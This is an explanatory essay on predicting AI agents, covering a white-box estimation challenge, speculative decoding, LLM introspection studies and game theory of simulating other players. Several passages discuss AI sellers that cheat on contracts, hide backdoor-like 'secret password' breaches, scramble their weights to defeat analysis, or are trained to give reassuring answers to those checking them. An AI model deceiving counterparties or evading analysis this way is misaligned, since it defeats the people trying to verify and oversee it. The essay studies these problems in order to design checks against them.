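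AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* explains that the networks in the first phase were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. The budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of each network. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling".

These variations involved a good deal of analysis. Several teams replaced random inputs with a set of 66,048 directions, spread almost as evenly as is mathematically possible. Many also identified neurons that were always active or always silent in a given network and did no further computation on them. One team found that neurons that fire only once in a thousand runs can have a large effect later in the network, and that removing slightly too many of them doubled the error. So the best way to learn about these networks was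 to run them, using their weights to decide how.

Methods that relied on cumulants alone did poorly because their errors build up with depth. The entrant 01-1 found that the best one it tried had about 17 times the squared error of its own sampling method, and that adding the fourth cumulant improved the result by only 0.4%. Another team replaced the estimated means and covariances in every layer with the true values, which contestants would not have had. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that even this version would have placed only about fifth.

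In *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, another entrant, keenanpepper, trained a neural network on 500,000 random networks to do the propagation, but still concluded that sampling does better at this width and depth. In reply, jamesrahenry measured where each approach does better by comparing a simple method that tracks only means and covariances with plain sampling that uses the same amount of arithmetic. The table gives the squared error of the analysis divided by that of sampling, so analysis is more accurate wherever the number is below 1.

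| Layers | 64 neurons wide | 256 neurons wide | 1,024 neurons wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

At the network size used in the first phase, the two simple methods performed about equally well, and contestants had found more ways to improve sampling. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, explicitly to make cumulant methods more competitive. The budget again allowed about 65,000 runs.

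This reversed the result. In September the entrant 504aldo described, in *Everything we tried*, a cumulant method that was then about tenth on the public leaderboard. It scored about 200 times better than pure sampling while using a quarter of the budget. The method relied partly on an unexplained pattern, in which the part of the fourth cumulant that matters is nearly proportional to the covariances, with one constant per layer. The entrant fitted these constants on eight networks. The leaderboard was provisional, since the prizes depended on a later run with networks that no contestant had seen, but a factor of 200 is far too large to be explained by an easy set of test networks.

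Neither phase shows that one method is better in general. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error of cumulant propagation is at most proportional to (*L*/*n*)^*K*, where *L* is the number of layers, *n* the width and *K* the highest order of cumulant tracked. The ratio *L*/*n* was 1/8 in the first phase and 1/64 in the second. With third-order cumulants, the conjectured limit on the error is therefore 8³ = 512 times lower in the second phase, so the choice of network largely decided which method would win.

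### Why agents should be harder

An agent that works on a contract for weeks is in effect a very deep network, because a language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. For a model with 100 layers, each 10,000 neurons wide, *L*/*n* is 1/100 for a single token. If the model writes 10,000 tokens before deciding whether to deliver, the computation behind the decision may pass through a million layers in sequence, which makes the ratio 100. Raising a ratio greater than 1 to a higher power makes it larger, so tracking more cumulants would no longer help. The formula is a conjecture about random perceptrons and can only be a rough guide to language models, but it suggests that the methods that won the second phase would fail on agents.

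Those million layers also reuse the same weights. The center expects this to make recurrent networks, which apply one set of weights at every step, much harder to analyse than perceptrons. For example, if a signal passes through two independent random weights, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, their product averages zero, but if it passes through the same weight twice, the product is always 1. Most such effects cancel out in a random perceptron because every layer has new weights, while in a recurrent network they can accumulate into patterns that a calculation based on independence leaves out. The AlgZoo networks that process lists of numbers are recurrent, which may be partly why they are so difficult to analyse.

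Recurrent networks can also carry out any computation, given enough neurons and time, so a method that handled all of them would have to handle every program that fits within the time limit. The center considers this case explicitly. If its principle holds for a universal computer, which runs whatever program it receives, then it holds for every other type of network too. A single estimator could then deduce the average output of any program limited to a million steps, given a suitable explanation no longer than roughly the length of the program. This doesn't contradict the theorems about prediction, because the estimator is allowed as much time as the program takes to run and can use the explanation. But the evidence for the principle so far comes from much simpler cases, such as random perceptrons and random logical formulas.

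An agent's inputs pose a further difficulty. In the tests, every input was drawn from a known bell curve. A seller's inputs are messages from customers and suppliers, and the buyer cannot work out what they contain from the seller's weights. *A Mike's-Eye View* accepts that the analyst has to learn such things from data, and argues that this is safe because nobody has optimised the world to fool the analyst. That is less convincing when some of the messages come from rivals. What the seller reads in the third month also depends partly on what it wrote in the second, so the buyer would need statistics for the whole exchange, including the other agents in it.

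### What a better analyst could change

A superintelligence would not share all of the researchers' limitations. The center never expected people to understand the explanations, which could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, as long as an algorithm could use them. The attempt on 432 parameters failed partly because the researchers could not find features that humans could describe, and a superintelligence could use features that humans cannot describe.

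AI is already speeding up this research. Anthropic's model Claude wrote all of 504aldo's code under one person's direction, and the code brought the score down to about a seventieth of the organisers' example program's. But keenanpepper, who also used AI for much of the work, discovered only when writing up the results that the program's central component did nothing, although it used 61% of the computing. Much faster research could well produce a method for trained networks, and no theorem rules one out.

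Finding the explanation may still take more computing than using it. The rules of a few board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed determine every weight of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play those games. This description is very short, but one would have to repeat the training to learn anything from it about how AlphaZero plays. A useful explanation has to be quick to use as well as short. The center proposes building the explanation during training, by recording each piece of structure as it forms. It conjectures that this would take no more computing than the training itself, up to a constant factor, so a developer might get a network and its explanation with about twice the computing needed for the network alone.

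If that works, the developer could learn a lot about the network without running it. Wu and colleagues point out that one could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play. Developers could also use such estimates in training to remove a rare breach that had not occurred in any episode. Wu and colleagues tried this kind of training on a very small scale, teaching a network 8 neurons wide to imitate one 16 neurons wide. It worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

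The buyer is in a weaker position than the developer, because it has the seller's weights but did not watch the training. The seller could hand over the explanation, but the buyer might be unable to check it as it could check a proof, because the center doesn't require explanations to be checkable. Suppose the seller's makers tried a huge number of networks and kept one that, by sheer luck, breaks contracts unusually often. There may be no short, checkable reason for its behaviour, so an honest seller could only state that the network happens to break contracts often, and a dishonest one could leave this out. The center mentions that a version with checkable explanations might be possible if the estimator had more time, by a factor equal to the size of the network's description. For a trillion weights, that factor is at least a trillion, so running copies would take far less compute.

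Sellers could also deliberately make analysis harder. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no reasonably fast observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. *A Mike's-Eye View* concludes that if somebody did this to a network's weights, standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case, which is a large part of why the center wants to watch networks as they train. The cryptographers' belief rests on unproved assumptions that a superintelligence might overturn. If the assumptions hold, greater intelligence alone would not let a buyer read the seller's intentions from its weights. But the scrambled program must still make the same decisions as the original, so the buyer could learn about those decisions by running a copy.

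## Would a cheaper model of the agent be good enough?

Customers know whether a seller delivered, even if it scrambles its code. A buyer can build a behavioural model of the seller from its past dealings, its goals and the habits of similar sellers, without looking at the code. This is roughly what rhollerith meant by causal models. The model could be a few rules about what the seller wants, a statistical summary of its record, or a small network trained to imitate it.

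### Theory or simulation

Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether people predict one another in this way. The theory-theory holds that everybody has a largely unconscious theory of how minds work, with laws such as "people do what they believe will get them what they want". In 1986, Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed that we instead use our own minds as models of other people's, and Alvin Goldman soon took up the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess opponent. You imagine being in her place, with her position and goals, decide on a move, and expect her to make it.

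One argument for this view is that you already have the machinery for making decisions, so you don't need to store a theory of it as well. This argument applies poorly to programs, because a copy of the seller needs as much computation as the seller itself, while a stored rule about sellers needs almost none. It works only if the buyer and seller run on the same underlying model, since the buyer can then consider what it would do itself.

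Daniel Dennett objected that simulating something is really a way of applying a theory about it. If you pretend to be a suspension bridge and wonder what you will do when the wind blows, your answer depends on what you know about physics, and he saw no reason why pretending to be another person should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that this is true of bridges but not of systems like yourself, because you can run the same process they do. An exact copy of a program is the extreme case of such similarity, so whoever runs it needs no theory of how it works. An agent that imagines being a very different agent does need a theory, so it is really using a behavioural model.

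The critics also had experimental evidence. In *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, Nichols, Stich and colleagues gave 15 people a lottery ticket each and let another 15 choose one of three. A few minutes later, they asked each person what price they would sell the ticket back for. Those who had chosen their ticket wanted $6.29 on average, and the others wanted $1.60. Another 77 people watched a video of somebody either choosing or receiving a ticket and predicted the price. Leaving out predictions above $15, they expected $4.62 with a choice and $3.47 without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Later replications cast doubt on whether the choice itself causes the effect, but the observers clearly didn't foresee how much the sellers' prices would differ.

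Nichols and colleagues argued that a simulation can go wrong either because the predictor's decision-making differs from the other person's or because the predictor gives it the wrong inputs. They thought both unlikely here, since the observers came from the same population and had watched the whole scene, and concluded that the observers were using a theory that didn't include this quirk. Heal (1996), in *Simulation and Cognitive Penetrability*, replied that knowledge can affect simulations too, and that these errors concerned irrational behaviour. She later limited simulation to rational steps, such as going from wanting sushi to deciding to call a sushi restaurant. Predicting what a drug will do to someone's thoughts takes a theory.

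An exact copy of a program removes the first source of error but not the second. If the seller had a quirk like the one in the lottery experiment, a copy would show it in a situation that triggered it, even if nobody had noticed it before. A behavioural model would miss it unless the record included similar cases. Heal's limit doesn't apply to copies, which reproduce irrational steps as easily as rational ones. A behavioural model does best with rational agents, because their goals and beliefs explain most of what they do. If advanced agents have fewer quirks than people, that supports rhollerith's view.

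Many philosophers now think that people use both methods. Stich and Nichols, in *Cognitive penetrability, rationality and restricted simulation*, go further and argue that it isn't useful to ask which side is right, because the word "simulation" covers too many different processes. Cannell and rhollerith had the same problem with the word.

### Guessing a language model's next words

Speculative decoding, a common technique for speeding up language models, also measures how well a small model can predict a large one. A language model normally needs a full pass through its network for every token it writes. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in a single pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one, and the draft model continues from there.

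Sharma (2026), in *When Is a Draft Accepted?*, sets out the usual rule. If the large model gives a token probability *p* and the draft model gave it probability *q*, the large model accepts it with probability *p*/*q*, or always if *p* is larger. After a rejection, it picks a replacement from the tokens that the draft model had underrated. The finished text then follows exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. The chance of accepting a guess is the overlap between the two sets of probabilities,

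Σ min(*p*(*x*), *q*(*x*)),

added up over all possible tokens *x*. Suppose the next word is "deliver" or "cancel". If the large model gives these 70% and 30% and the draft model gives them 50% each, the overlap is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. A draft model with exactly the right probabilities would have an acceptance rate of 100% even if the next word were a coin toss, so the rate doesn't measure how certain anyone can be of the next word.

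Acceptance rates are often high. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022), draft models around a hundred times smaller than the large model mostly had rates between 50% and 90%. Even a trivial model that used only the previous token had a rate of 20% on English-to-German translation. In *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, Meng (2026) used a draft model with 1.5 billion weights to predict a 7-billion-weight model's reasoning on maths problems, and the acceptance rate was about 92%.

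The rates drop quickly when several guesses in a row have to be right. In *AngelSpec* (2026), the large model accepted the first guess 81% of the time, the first two 65%, and all three 52%. If each guess independently had an 81.4% chance of being accepted, the last two figures would be 66% and 54%, so the errors compounded about as independent errors would.

A draft model can also fail on text unlike its training texts. Kumar, Sanghavi and Das (2026), in *Test-Time Speculation*, studied draft models whose training texts were typically shorter than 2,000 tokens. After about 20,000 tokens, the average number of tokens gained per check fell to 1.1 for one widely used draft model, where 1 means no time is saved. In another test, after 12,000 tokens, the draft model gave a probability of 1 in 600 to the token that the large model rated most likely, although the large model had become more certain.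 Meng found no such decline over the first 8,000 to 12,000 tokens with draft models that had not been trained to imitate the large one. This suggests that the cause is the mismatch with the training texts and not length itself.

These figures don't show that the buyer could do without the full model. Speculative decoding saves time but not computation, because the large model still processes every token. The large model also corrects the small one every few words, and a buyer relying on the small model alone would get no corrections. But the buyer doesn't need to predict every word correctly, since two versions of a message can differ in half their words and still both accept the rival's offer.

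### Can a language model predict itself?

If an agent's record contained everything relevant to its behaviour, another model trained on that record should predict the agent as well as the agent predicts itself. Binder and colleagues tested this in 2024. They trained one language model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second model did, which they took as evidence that it had access to information about itself that its behaviour didn't reveal.

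A simpler explanation is that a model is more similar to itself than to any other model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controlled for this by comparing each model with others that had nearly identical knowledge. It asked the models about language, for example whether a sentence was grammatical, and checked their answers against the probabilities they gave to sentences. Without special training, the models predicted themselves no better than the nearly identical models predicted them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier test in which models had to predict which of two equally suitable decision rules they would follow. They did only slightly better than chance.

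Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that Binder's result is consistent with a model simulating its own computation. They also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own internal activity, and found that simple classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well. The models may therefore not have used any information about their internal activity. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) offers evidence in favour of self-prediction, reporting that training a model to explain itself takes much less data than training it to explain another model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results on privileged access mixed.

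It hardly matters to the buyer whether this counts as introspection. If similarity makes a good predictor, a copy of the seller should be the best one. The buyer could ask a copy what it would do if a rival offered double in the third month. This still requires running the copy, but only for a paragraph of text instead of three simulated months. The answer may be wrong, and the seller's makers could train the seller to give reassuring answers, so the buyer would have to compare some of the answers with what copies do in full episodes.

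### How 99% accuracy can mislead

Suppose a behavioural model predicts each of the seller's steps with 99% accuracy, and the seller takes 100 steps before it delivers or defaults. If the errors are independent, the chance that the model gets every step right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 90% would require an error rate of about one in 1,000, or about one in 100,000 if the seller took 10,000 steps.

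Errors are rarely independent. They may all fall in a few difficult episodes, in which case the model predicts most episodes perfectly. One error can also cause others, since a model that gets one message wrong then predicts the rest of a conversation that the seller never had. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) describes the same problem in weather forecasting, where small errors in the initial measurements grow larger the further ahead the forecast goes. A full copy can also diverge from the real agent if its simulated surroundings are wrong.

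A buyer can avoid much of this by predicting the result directly, since delivery may be predictable even if the seller's individual steps are not. The buyer could train a model to predict from a new contract, before the seller starts, whether the seller will deliver. The model would not predict the intermediate steps, so errors in them could not compound.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of such a model. Suppose the seller has had 10,000 contracts and broken 100 of them. A model that always predicts that the seller will keep the contract is right 99% of the time but catches none of the breaches. Another model flags 200 contracts, including 80 of the 100 broken ones. It is far more useful, even though its 120 false alarms and 20 missed breaches lower its accuracy to 98.6%.

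The decisions that matter most are often the hardest to predict. Meng looked at words such as "wait", "however" and "check", where the large model stops to reconsider its reasoning. The large model accepted 79% of the draft model's predictions at these words, compared with at least 93% for numbers and mathematical operators. It accepted only 44% when the draft model came from a different family. Meng also tried training the draft model with extra weight on the uncertain points, but this didn't increase the number of tokens accepted per check.

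A seller's record will contain thousands of routine deliveries but perhaps no case in which a rival offered double the price. Human experts also have trouble learning to predict when they see few similar cases. *How Feasible* contrasts weather forecasters, who become good at their work by facing the same task repeatedly and soon learning whether they were right, with intelligence analysts, who face a new problem each time and may never find out. Experienced analysts are often not much better than beginners. A seller can also exploit a buyer's reliance on its record by keeping every small contract until a breach is worth more than its reputation.

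### A cheap model with a copy in reserve

A buyer can use a behavioural model of an agent for most predictions and run a copy of the agent only when the model's prediction is uncertain and the stakes are high. Suppose a prediction from the model costs a tenth of a cent, running a copy costs $1, and the buyer has a million decisions to predict. Running a copy for every decision would cost $1 million. If the buyer uses the model every time and also runs a copy in 2% of cases, it pays $1,000 for the model and $20,000 for the copies.

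A simple rule is to run a copy if the chance that the model is wrong, multiplied by the cost of a mistake, is more than the price of an episode. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of being wrong, and a $1 episode would settle whether it is. If a mistake would cost $50, the expected loss is 50 cents, so the buyer should accept the model's prediction. If a mistake would cost $10,000, the expected loss is $100, so the buyer should run the copy.

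Language models can already work this way. Sharma mentions SPRINTER, a 2025 system in which a verifier checks the draft model's guesses and calls the large model only when it rejects one. Unlike in ordinary speculative decoding, the large model doesn't check all of the text. It is hard to know when the large model should check. *PARD-2* (2026) found that the large model's confidence strongly predicts which guesses it will accept, but measuring that confidence requires running the large model. The buyer needs a warning from the cheaper model or from something else that costs as little to run.

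That warning is least reliable where the buyer most needs it. A model trained only on ordinary contracts may make a fully confident prediction about a seller with a secret password, because nothing about the case looks unusual. The buyer can run copies to check a random sample of the confident predictions and estimate how often they are wrong. This catches common errors but would almost never reveal a one-in-a-million breach.

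Running copies also improves the cheaper model, since every episode is a new training example. When Kumar and colleagues used the large model's checks to update the draft model during use, the number of tokens accepted per check rose by 41% on average. In *AngelSpec*, training the draft model on the large model's text raised the rate of three correct guesses in a row from 27% to 52%. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) cites an earlier study in which training the draft model to imitate the large one also raised acceptance.

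Firms might therefore run most of the copies while building the model. If a firm ran 100,000 episodes of the seller for $100,000 and sold the resulting model to a thousand customers, each would pay $100 and could then make predictions for a fraction of a cent. The number of simulations would depend less on how many predictions people wanted than on how often the seller changed, because each major change would require new episodes. It would also depend on how many cases the model couldn't predict confidently. If people wanted a very large number of predictions and 2% of them still needed a copy, that would be a lot of copies, but a fiftieth as many as running one for every prediction.

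### When one agent is much more capable

If a small program could predict every move of a much stronger chess player, it could play those moves itself and would be just as strong. A model that takes less compute to run and is weaker than the agent therefore can't predict everything the agent does in difficult situations, although it may predict that the agent will succeed. Draft models predict large models well because most of what a large model writes is easy to guess.

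A copy doesn't have this limitation. A program that loses to human amateurs could beat KataGo after practising on a copy of KataGo's network. So copies are especially valuable to the weaker side, if it can get the code and afford the computing.

A predictor that is much more capable than the agent may be able to see all of the seller's alternatives and work out from the seller's goals which one it will choose. But greater ability isn't enough by itself. A chess master who assumes that a beginner will find the best move will often be wrong. Simulation theory predicts errors of this kind in people, who tend to expect others to do what they would do themselves. Meng's two draft models were about the same size, yet the one from the large model's own family was much better at predicting when the large model would reconsider. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026)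 recommends judging a draft model by how many of its guesses the large model accepts, and not just by its general language ability.

A capable predictor can learn the agent's quirks from its record, and will probably need fewer examples than a weaker one. *How Feasible* reports that the best participants in a large forecasting contest predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. A superintelligence might predict people or older AI systems much further ahead than that, and seldom need to run a copy.

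Agents of similar ability have more trouble predicting one another with little compute. If the seller thinks for ten minutes about a difficult offer, a buyer that is no smarter may need about ten minutes to work out the seller's choice. Running a copy of the seller would take about as long, but would avoid mistakes about how the seller thinks. If one AI ended up far ahead of all the others, it could predict most of them with models that use little compute, but if many AIs remained close in ability, as Cannell expected, they would have more reason to run copies of one another.

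## When is it worth paying to simulate the other side?

A seller that expects buyers to run copies of it has a reason to behave better. So far the buyer has treated the seller's behaviour as a fixed fact that it could pay to learn. If every buyer checked, no seller would try to cheat and the checks would be a waste of money, but sellers would cheat if no buyer checked. How often agents simulate one another therefore depends on both sides' incentives as well as the price of a run.

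Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, analysed this situation mathematically. They begin with an ordinary game, in which two players choose actions without seeing each other's choice, and each combination of actions gives both of them a payoff. They then add one action for one of the players, the simulator. For a cost *c*, the simulator learns what the other player is about to do and makes the best response to it. If the simulated player has chosen action *b*, simulating gives the simulator

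max *u*₁(*a*, *b*) − *c*,

where *u*₁ is the simulator's payoff and the maximum is over all of its own actions *a*. The simulated player either doesn't find out that somebody has run a copy of it or can't react to this.

The usual prediction for such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player could gain by changing only its own strategy. A strategy can be mixed, meaning the player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. In a large market, "honest with probability 0.9" can also mean that nine in ten sellers are honest.

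### A trust game, worked through

Suppose a deal with an honest seller is worth 1 to each side. If the seller cheats, it gets 2 and the buyer loses 1. If the buyer walks away, both get 0. Simulating the seller lowers the buyer's payoff by 0.1, and the buyer then trusts an honest seller and walks away from a cheat. The buyer's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Seller is honest | Seller cheats |
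|---|---|---|
| Buyer trusts blindly | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Buyer walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Buyer simulates | 0.9, 1 | −0.1, 0 |

Without the last row, the seller earns more by cheating a buyer who trusts it, so the buyer walks away and both get 0.

Simulation adds an equilibrium in which the buyer and seller trade. Let *h* be the probability that the seller is honest, and let the buyer simulate with probability *s* and trust blindly with probability 1 − *s*. A player randomises between two actions only if both have the same expected payoff, since otherwise it would always choose the better one.

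The seller gets 1 if it is honest, whether or not the buyer simulates. If it cheats, it gets 2 when the buyer trusts it without simulating and 0 when the buyer simulates. If the buyer simulates with probability *s*, a cheating seller gets 2(1 − *s*) on average. Honesty and cheating yield the same when 2(1 − *s*) = 1, so *s* = 1/2.

A buyer who trusts blindly earns *h* − (1 − *h*) = 2*h* − 1 on average. A buyer who simulates earns 1 if the seller is honest and 0 if not, minus the cost *c*, which averages *h* − *c*. The two are equal when 2*h* − 1 = *h* − *c*, so *h* = 1 − *c* = 0.9. The buyer then earns 0.8 on average either way, which is better than walking away, and the seller earns 1.

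In a hundred deals, the buyer simulates fifty times, at a total cost of 5. Ten sellers try to cheat. The buyer catches five of them and loses a total of 5 to the other five. It earns 90 from the honest sellers, which leaves 80 after subtracting the losses and the cost of simulating.

The general results of Kovařík and colleagues agree with this. In their formula, the rate of simulation is the seller's payoff from undetected cheating minus its payoff from honesty, divided by its payoff from undetected cheating minus its payoff from getting caught. Here, the rate is (2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = 1/2. They also prove that if a simulator randomises between simulating and not simulating, the information must be worth exactly what it costs. In the trust game, simulating saves the buyer from a loss of 1 in one case out of ten, so it is worth 0.1.

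In the paper's example, Alice can let a company's AI manage her $100,000. If the AI is honest, each side gains $25,000. If not, the company takes all $150,000. Simulating the AI costs $7,000. Under the same two conditions, the company cheats 7% of the time and Alice simulates five times out of six. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000, as in the paper.

Simulation lets the two sides cooperate, but the bad outcome remains possible. If the seller would be honest at most 10% of the time, the buyer does best to walk away without simulating, and the seller then has nothing to gain from becoming more honest.

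### Cheaper simulation, but not more of it

One might expect buyers to simulate more often as the price falls. In the trust game they don't:

| Cost of simulating | Honest sellers | Deals in which the buyer simulates | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 50% | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 50% | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 50% | 0.2 | 1 |
| above 0.5 | no trade | none | 0 | 0 |

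The buyer simulates just often enough to make cheating unprofitable. This rate depends on the seller's payoffs, which don't include the cost of simulating. The seller cheats just often enough to make simulating worth its cost, so the seller cheats less often when the cost falls. Kovařík and colleagues prove that every simulation game follows this pattern between a finite number of breakpoints in the cost. Between breakpoints, the simulator's equilibrium strategy can stay the same while the simulated player's probabilities change linearly with the cost. At a breakpoint, such as 0.5 here, the equilibrium can change abruptly.

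These results describe where behaviour settles, not how it gets there. If the cost of simulating dropped overnight from 0.1 to 0.01 while 90% of sellers were still honest, a buyer would get 0.89 by simulating and only 0.8 by trusting blindly. Buyers would simulate every deal until sellers became more honest.

How often the buyer has to simulate the seller depends on how tempting it is for the seller to cheat. If undetected cheating paid 10 instead of 2, the buyer would have to simulate 90% of the time. If it paid 2 but a seller caught cheating also had to pay a fine of 8, simulating 10% of the time would be enough. Advanced agents that could punish cheats heavily would therefore need few simulations to keep one another honest.

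Cheaper runs can still increase the total number of simulations by making smaller deals worth checking. In the trust game, simulation is useful only if it costs less than half of what an honest deal is worth to the buyer. At $1 per simulation, the deal must be worth more than $2. At a tenth of a cent, it need only be worth more than a fifth of a cent, and software agents might make many deals that small.

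Sellers gain from this too, but only when the cost crosses the threshold. A seller whose customers face a cost of 0.6 makes no sales, so it would pay a good deal to lower the cost to 0.4, for instance by making its code easier to run. It would pay nothing to lower the cost from 0.4 to 0.1, because it earns 1 either way.

### Games that simulation improves or ruins

Kovařík and colleagues extend the trust game result to a large class of games in which the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player. These are games in which both players would do better than in any equilibrium if the simulated player could publicly commit to an action first. If simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, such a game has an equilibrium with some simulation that is better for both players than every equilibrium without it. The proof also requires that whenever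 the simulator has several equally good responses, the simulated player is indifferent among them.

In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, being able to simulate the opponent can only help the simulator. Suppose one player picks a number from 1 to 10 and the other has to guess it, with the loser paying the winner 1. The guesser normally loses 0.8 per round on average, but with a free copy of its opponent it wins 1 every time. Go is also zero-sum, and the program that practised on a copy of KataGo went on to beat KataGo.

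The simulator can also end up worse off, even if simulating is free and voluntary. In one of the paper's examples, the simulated player would normally choose an action that gives the simulator a payoff of 2 and itself a payoff of 1. If it expects to be simulated, it can choose a different action. The simulator's best response to that action gives the simulator 1 and the simulated player 2.

Being able to simulate the other side hurts both players if their cooperation depends on a secret. In another example, two partners can earn 100 each from a joint project, and one of them would put its share in an account with a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords and the penalty for a wrong guess is severe, so the other partner wouldn't try to steal the money by guessing. But if it could run a copy of its partner for less than 100, it would learn the password and take the money,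 leaving it with 200 before the cost of the simulation. The partner with the account foresees this and refuses to start the project, so neither earns anything.

A moderate simulation cost can be better for both players than a very low or very high one. Kovařík and colleagues combine the password game with a bet that is heavily biased against the simulator unless it knows the other player's move. If a simulation costs 101, it isn't worth running one to steal the password, which gains only 100. It is still worth simulating occasionally to deter the other player from choosing the bet, and the two earn nearly 100 and 75 on average. If simulation were free or unaffordable, both would get nothing. Very cheap computing could therefore destroy some cooperation between agents that can't keep secrets from one another.

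How hard it is to work out whether simulation helps depends on the game. If no two payoffs are the same and simulation takes few resources, finding all the equilibria takes time proportional to the number of combinations of actions. If some payoffs are equal, a game with simulation can be as hard to solve as any two-player game. Determining whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as all the original ones is then co-NP-hard, which means that in the worst case it is at least as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution.

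### A seller with a private coin

In the 2023 model, the simulator learns exactly what the other player will do, even if that player chooses at random. This is realistic for a program whose random numbers come from a generator with a known starting value. But a seller could use a physical source of randomness that the buyer can't reproduce, so that the buyer's simulation reveals only the probability of each choice. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) call this mixed-strategy simulation, and they call the exact kind pure-strategy simulation. Against a program that plays rock, paper and scissors at random, a player who can use pure-strategy simulation wins every round, but mixed-strategy simulation is useless.

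The difference ruins the trust game. A seller about to submit a program that is always honest could instead submit one that is honest 99% of the time. A buyer that simulated it would still trust it, since the deal would be worth 0.98 on average. The seller can reduce the honesty to 55%, where the buyer expects to earn 0.1, just enough to cover the cost of simulating. It can then go down to 50%, because a buyer that has already paid for the simulation can't get the money back and will trust any program that doesn't lose money on average.

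So if buyers simulate, no seller will submit a program that is honest more than 50% of the time. A buyer that simulates then earns at most 0 from the deal, which is a loss of at least 0.1 after the cost of simulating. It would do better to walk away, so buyers don't simulate, and without simulation there is no trade.

Kovařík and colleagues generalise this to every game in which the simulated player sees the simulator's move before making its own, provided the simulated player never picks a response when another would be better for both. In these games, mixed-strategy simulation adds no equilibrium that is better for both players. Much ordinary trade has this form, since a seller usually knows whether the buyer has paid before deciding whether to deliver.

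Economists found a similar contrast earlier. Morgan, in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, compares rivals who can pay to see the first mover's effort with rivals who can pay to see how effective that effort was. If rivals can see only the effort, the first mover gains nothing from moving first, however little it costs to look. If they can see the result, the first mover keeps the whole advantage as long as looking is cheap enough.

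A seller would often be better off without a private source of randomness. In the trust game it earns 1 if the buyer can predict its exact choice and 0 if the buyer can predict only the probabilities, so it has good reason to run deterministically or to publish the starting value of its random numbers. It may be hard to prove that it uses no other source of randomness, since an agent connected to the outside world could, for example, base its choice on the exact arrival time of a message. The buyer can also predict only probabilities if the seller's choice depends on something the buyer can't know, such as a rival's private offer.

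The argument against simulation also depends on the buyer knowing that all sellers are equally calculating. In *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, Vardy (2004) studied players who can pay to see another's move. If neither player randomises, nobody pays even a tiny fee, because in equilibrium the observer already knows what it would see. In *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) object that there is nearly always some uncertainty about another player's rationality, preferences or beliefs, which makes looking worthwhile.

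Their objection matters in the trust game. Suppose a fifth of sellers run programs that are always honest, and the rest do whatever pays best. Without simulation, the rest would cheat and a buyer that trusted sellers would lose 0.6 per deal on average, so it walks away. With mixed-strategy simulation at a cost of 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which 10% of all sellers always cheat and 70% are honest half the time. If the buyer trusts without simulating, it earns 0.2 from the honest fifth, nothing on average from the 70%, and −0.1 from the 10% who always cheat, or 0.1 in total. Simulating lets it avoid that 10% but costs 0.1, so it also earns 0.1. If the buyer simulates a quarter of the time, sellers who do whatever pays best earn 1.5 whether their program always cheats or is honest half the time. Everyone is better off than without simulation, even though the buyer never learns what a half-honest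 seller will do.

### Where learning the probabilities is enough

Kovařík and colleagues also found games in which mixed-strategy simulation helps without any such honest minority. In some of them, the simulator can choose how much to trust the other side. For example, Alice can lend a robot $100,000. If she trusts it fully, they each gain $20,000 when the robot is honest, but it takes her $100,000 when it isn't. She can also use a safer arrangement, which the robot can't tell apart from full trust. They then each gain only $10,000 when the robot is honest, but it can steal at most $25,000.

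If Alice simulates the robot and learns that it is honest less than about 88% of the time, she does better with the safer arrangement. That would cut the robot's average gain from about $29,000 to $12,000, so its owner has a reason to keep it at 88%. At that level, full trust earns Alice about $5,900, more than enough to pay for a $2,000 simulation. In equilibrium, the owner submits a robot that always steals in about 8% of cases, and otherwise submits one that is honest 88% of the time. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise uses the safer arrangement without simulating. On average, she gains about $3,400 and the owner about $17,000. The proof for the general case requires that the safer option have a better ratio of gain to risk, and that the simulated side gain enough when it is honest and fully trusted.

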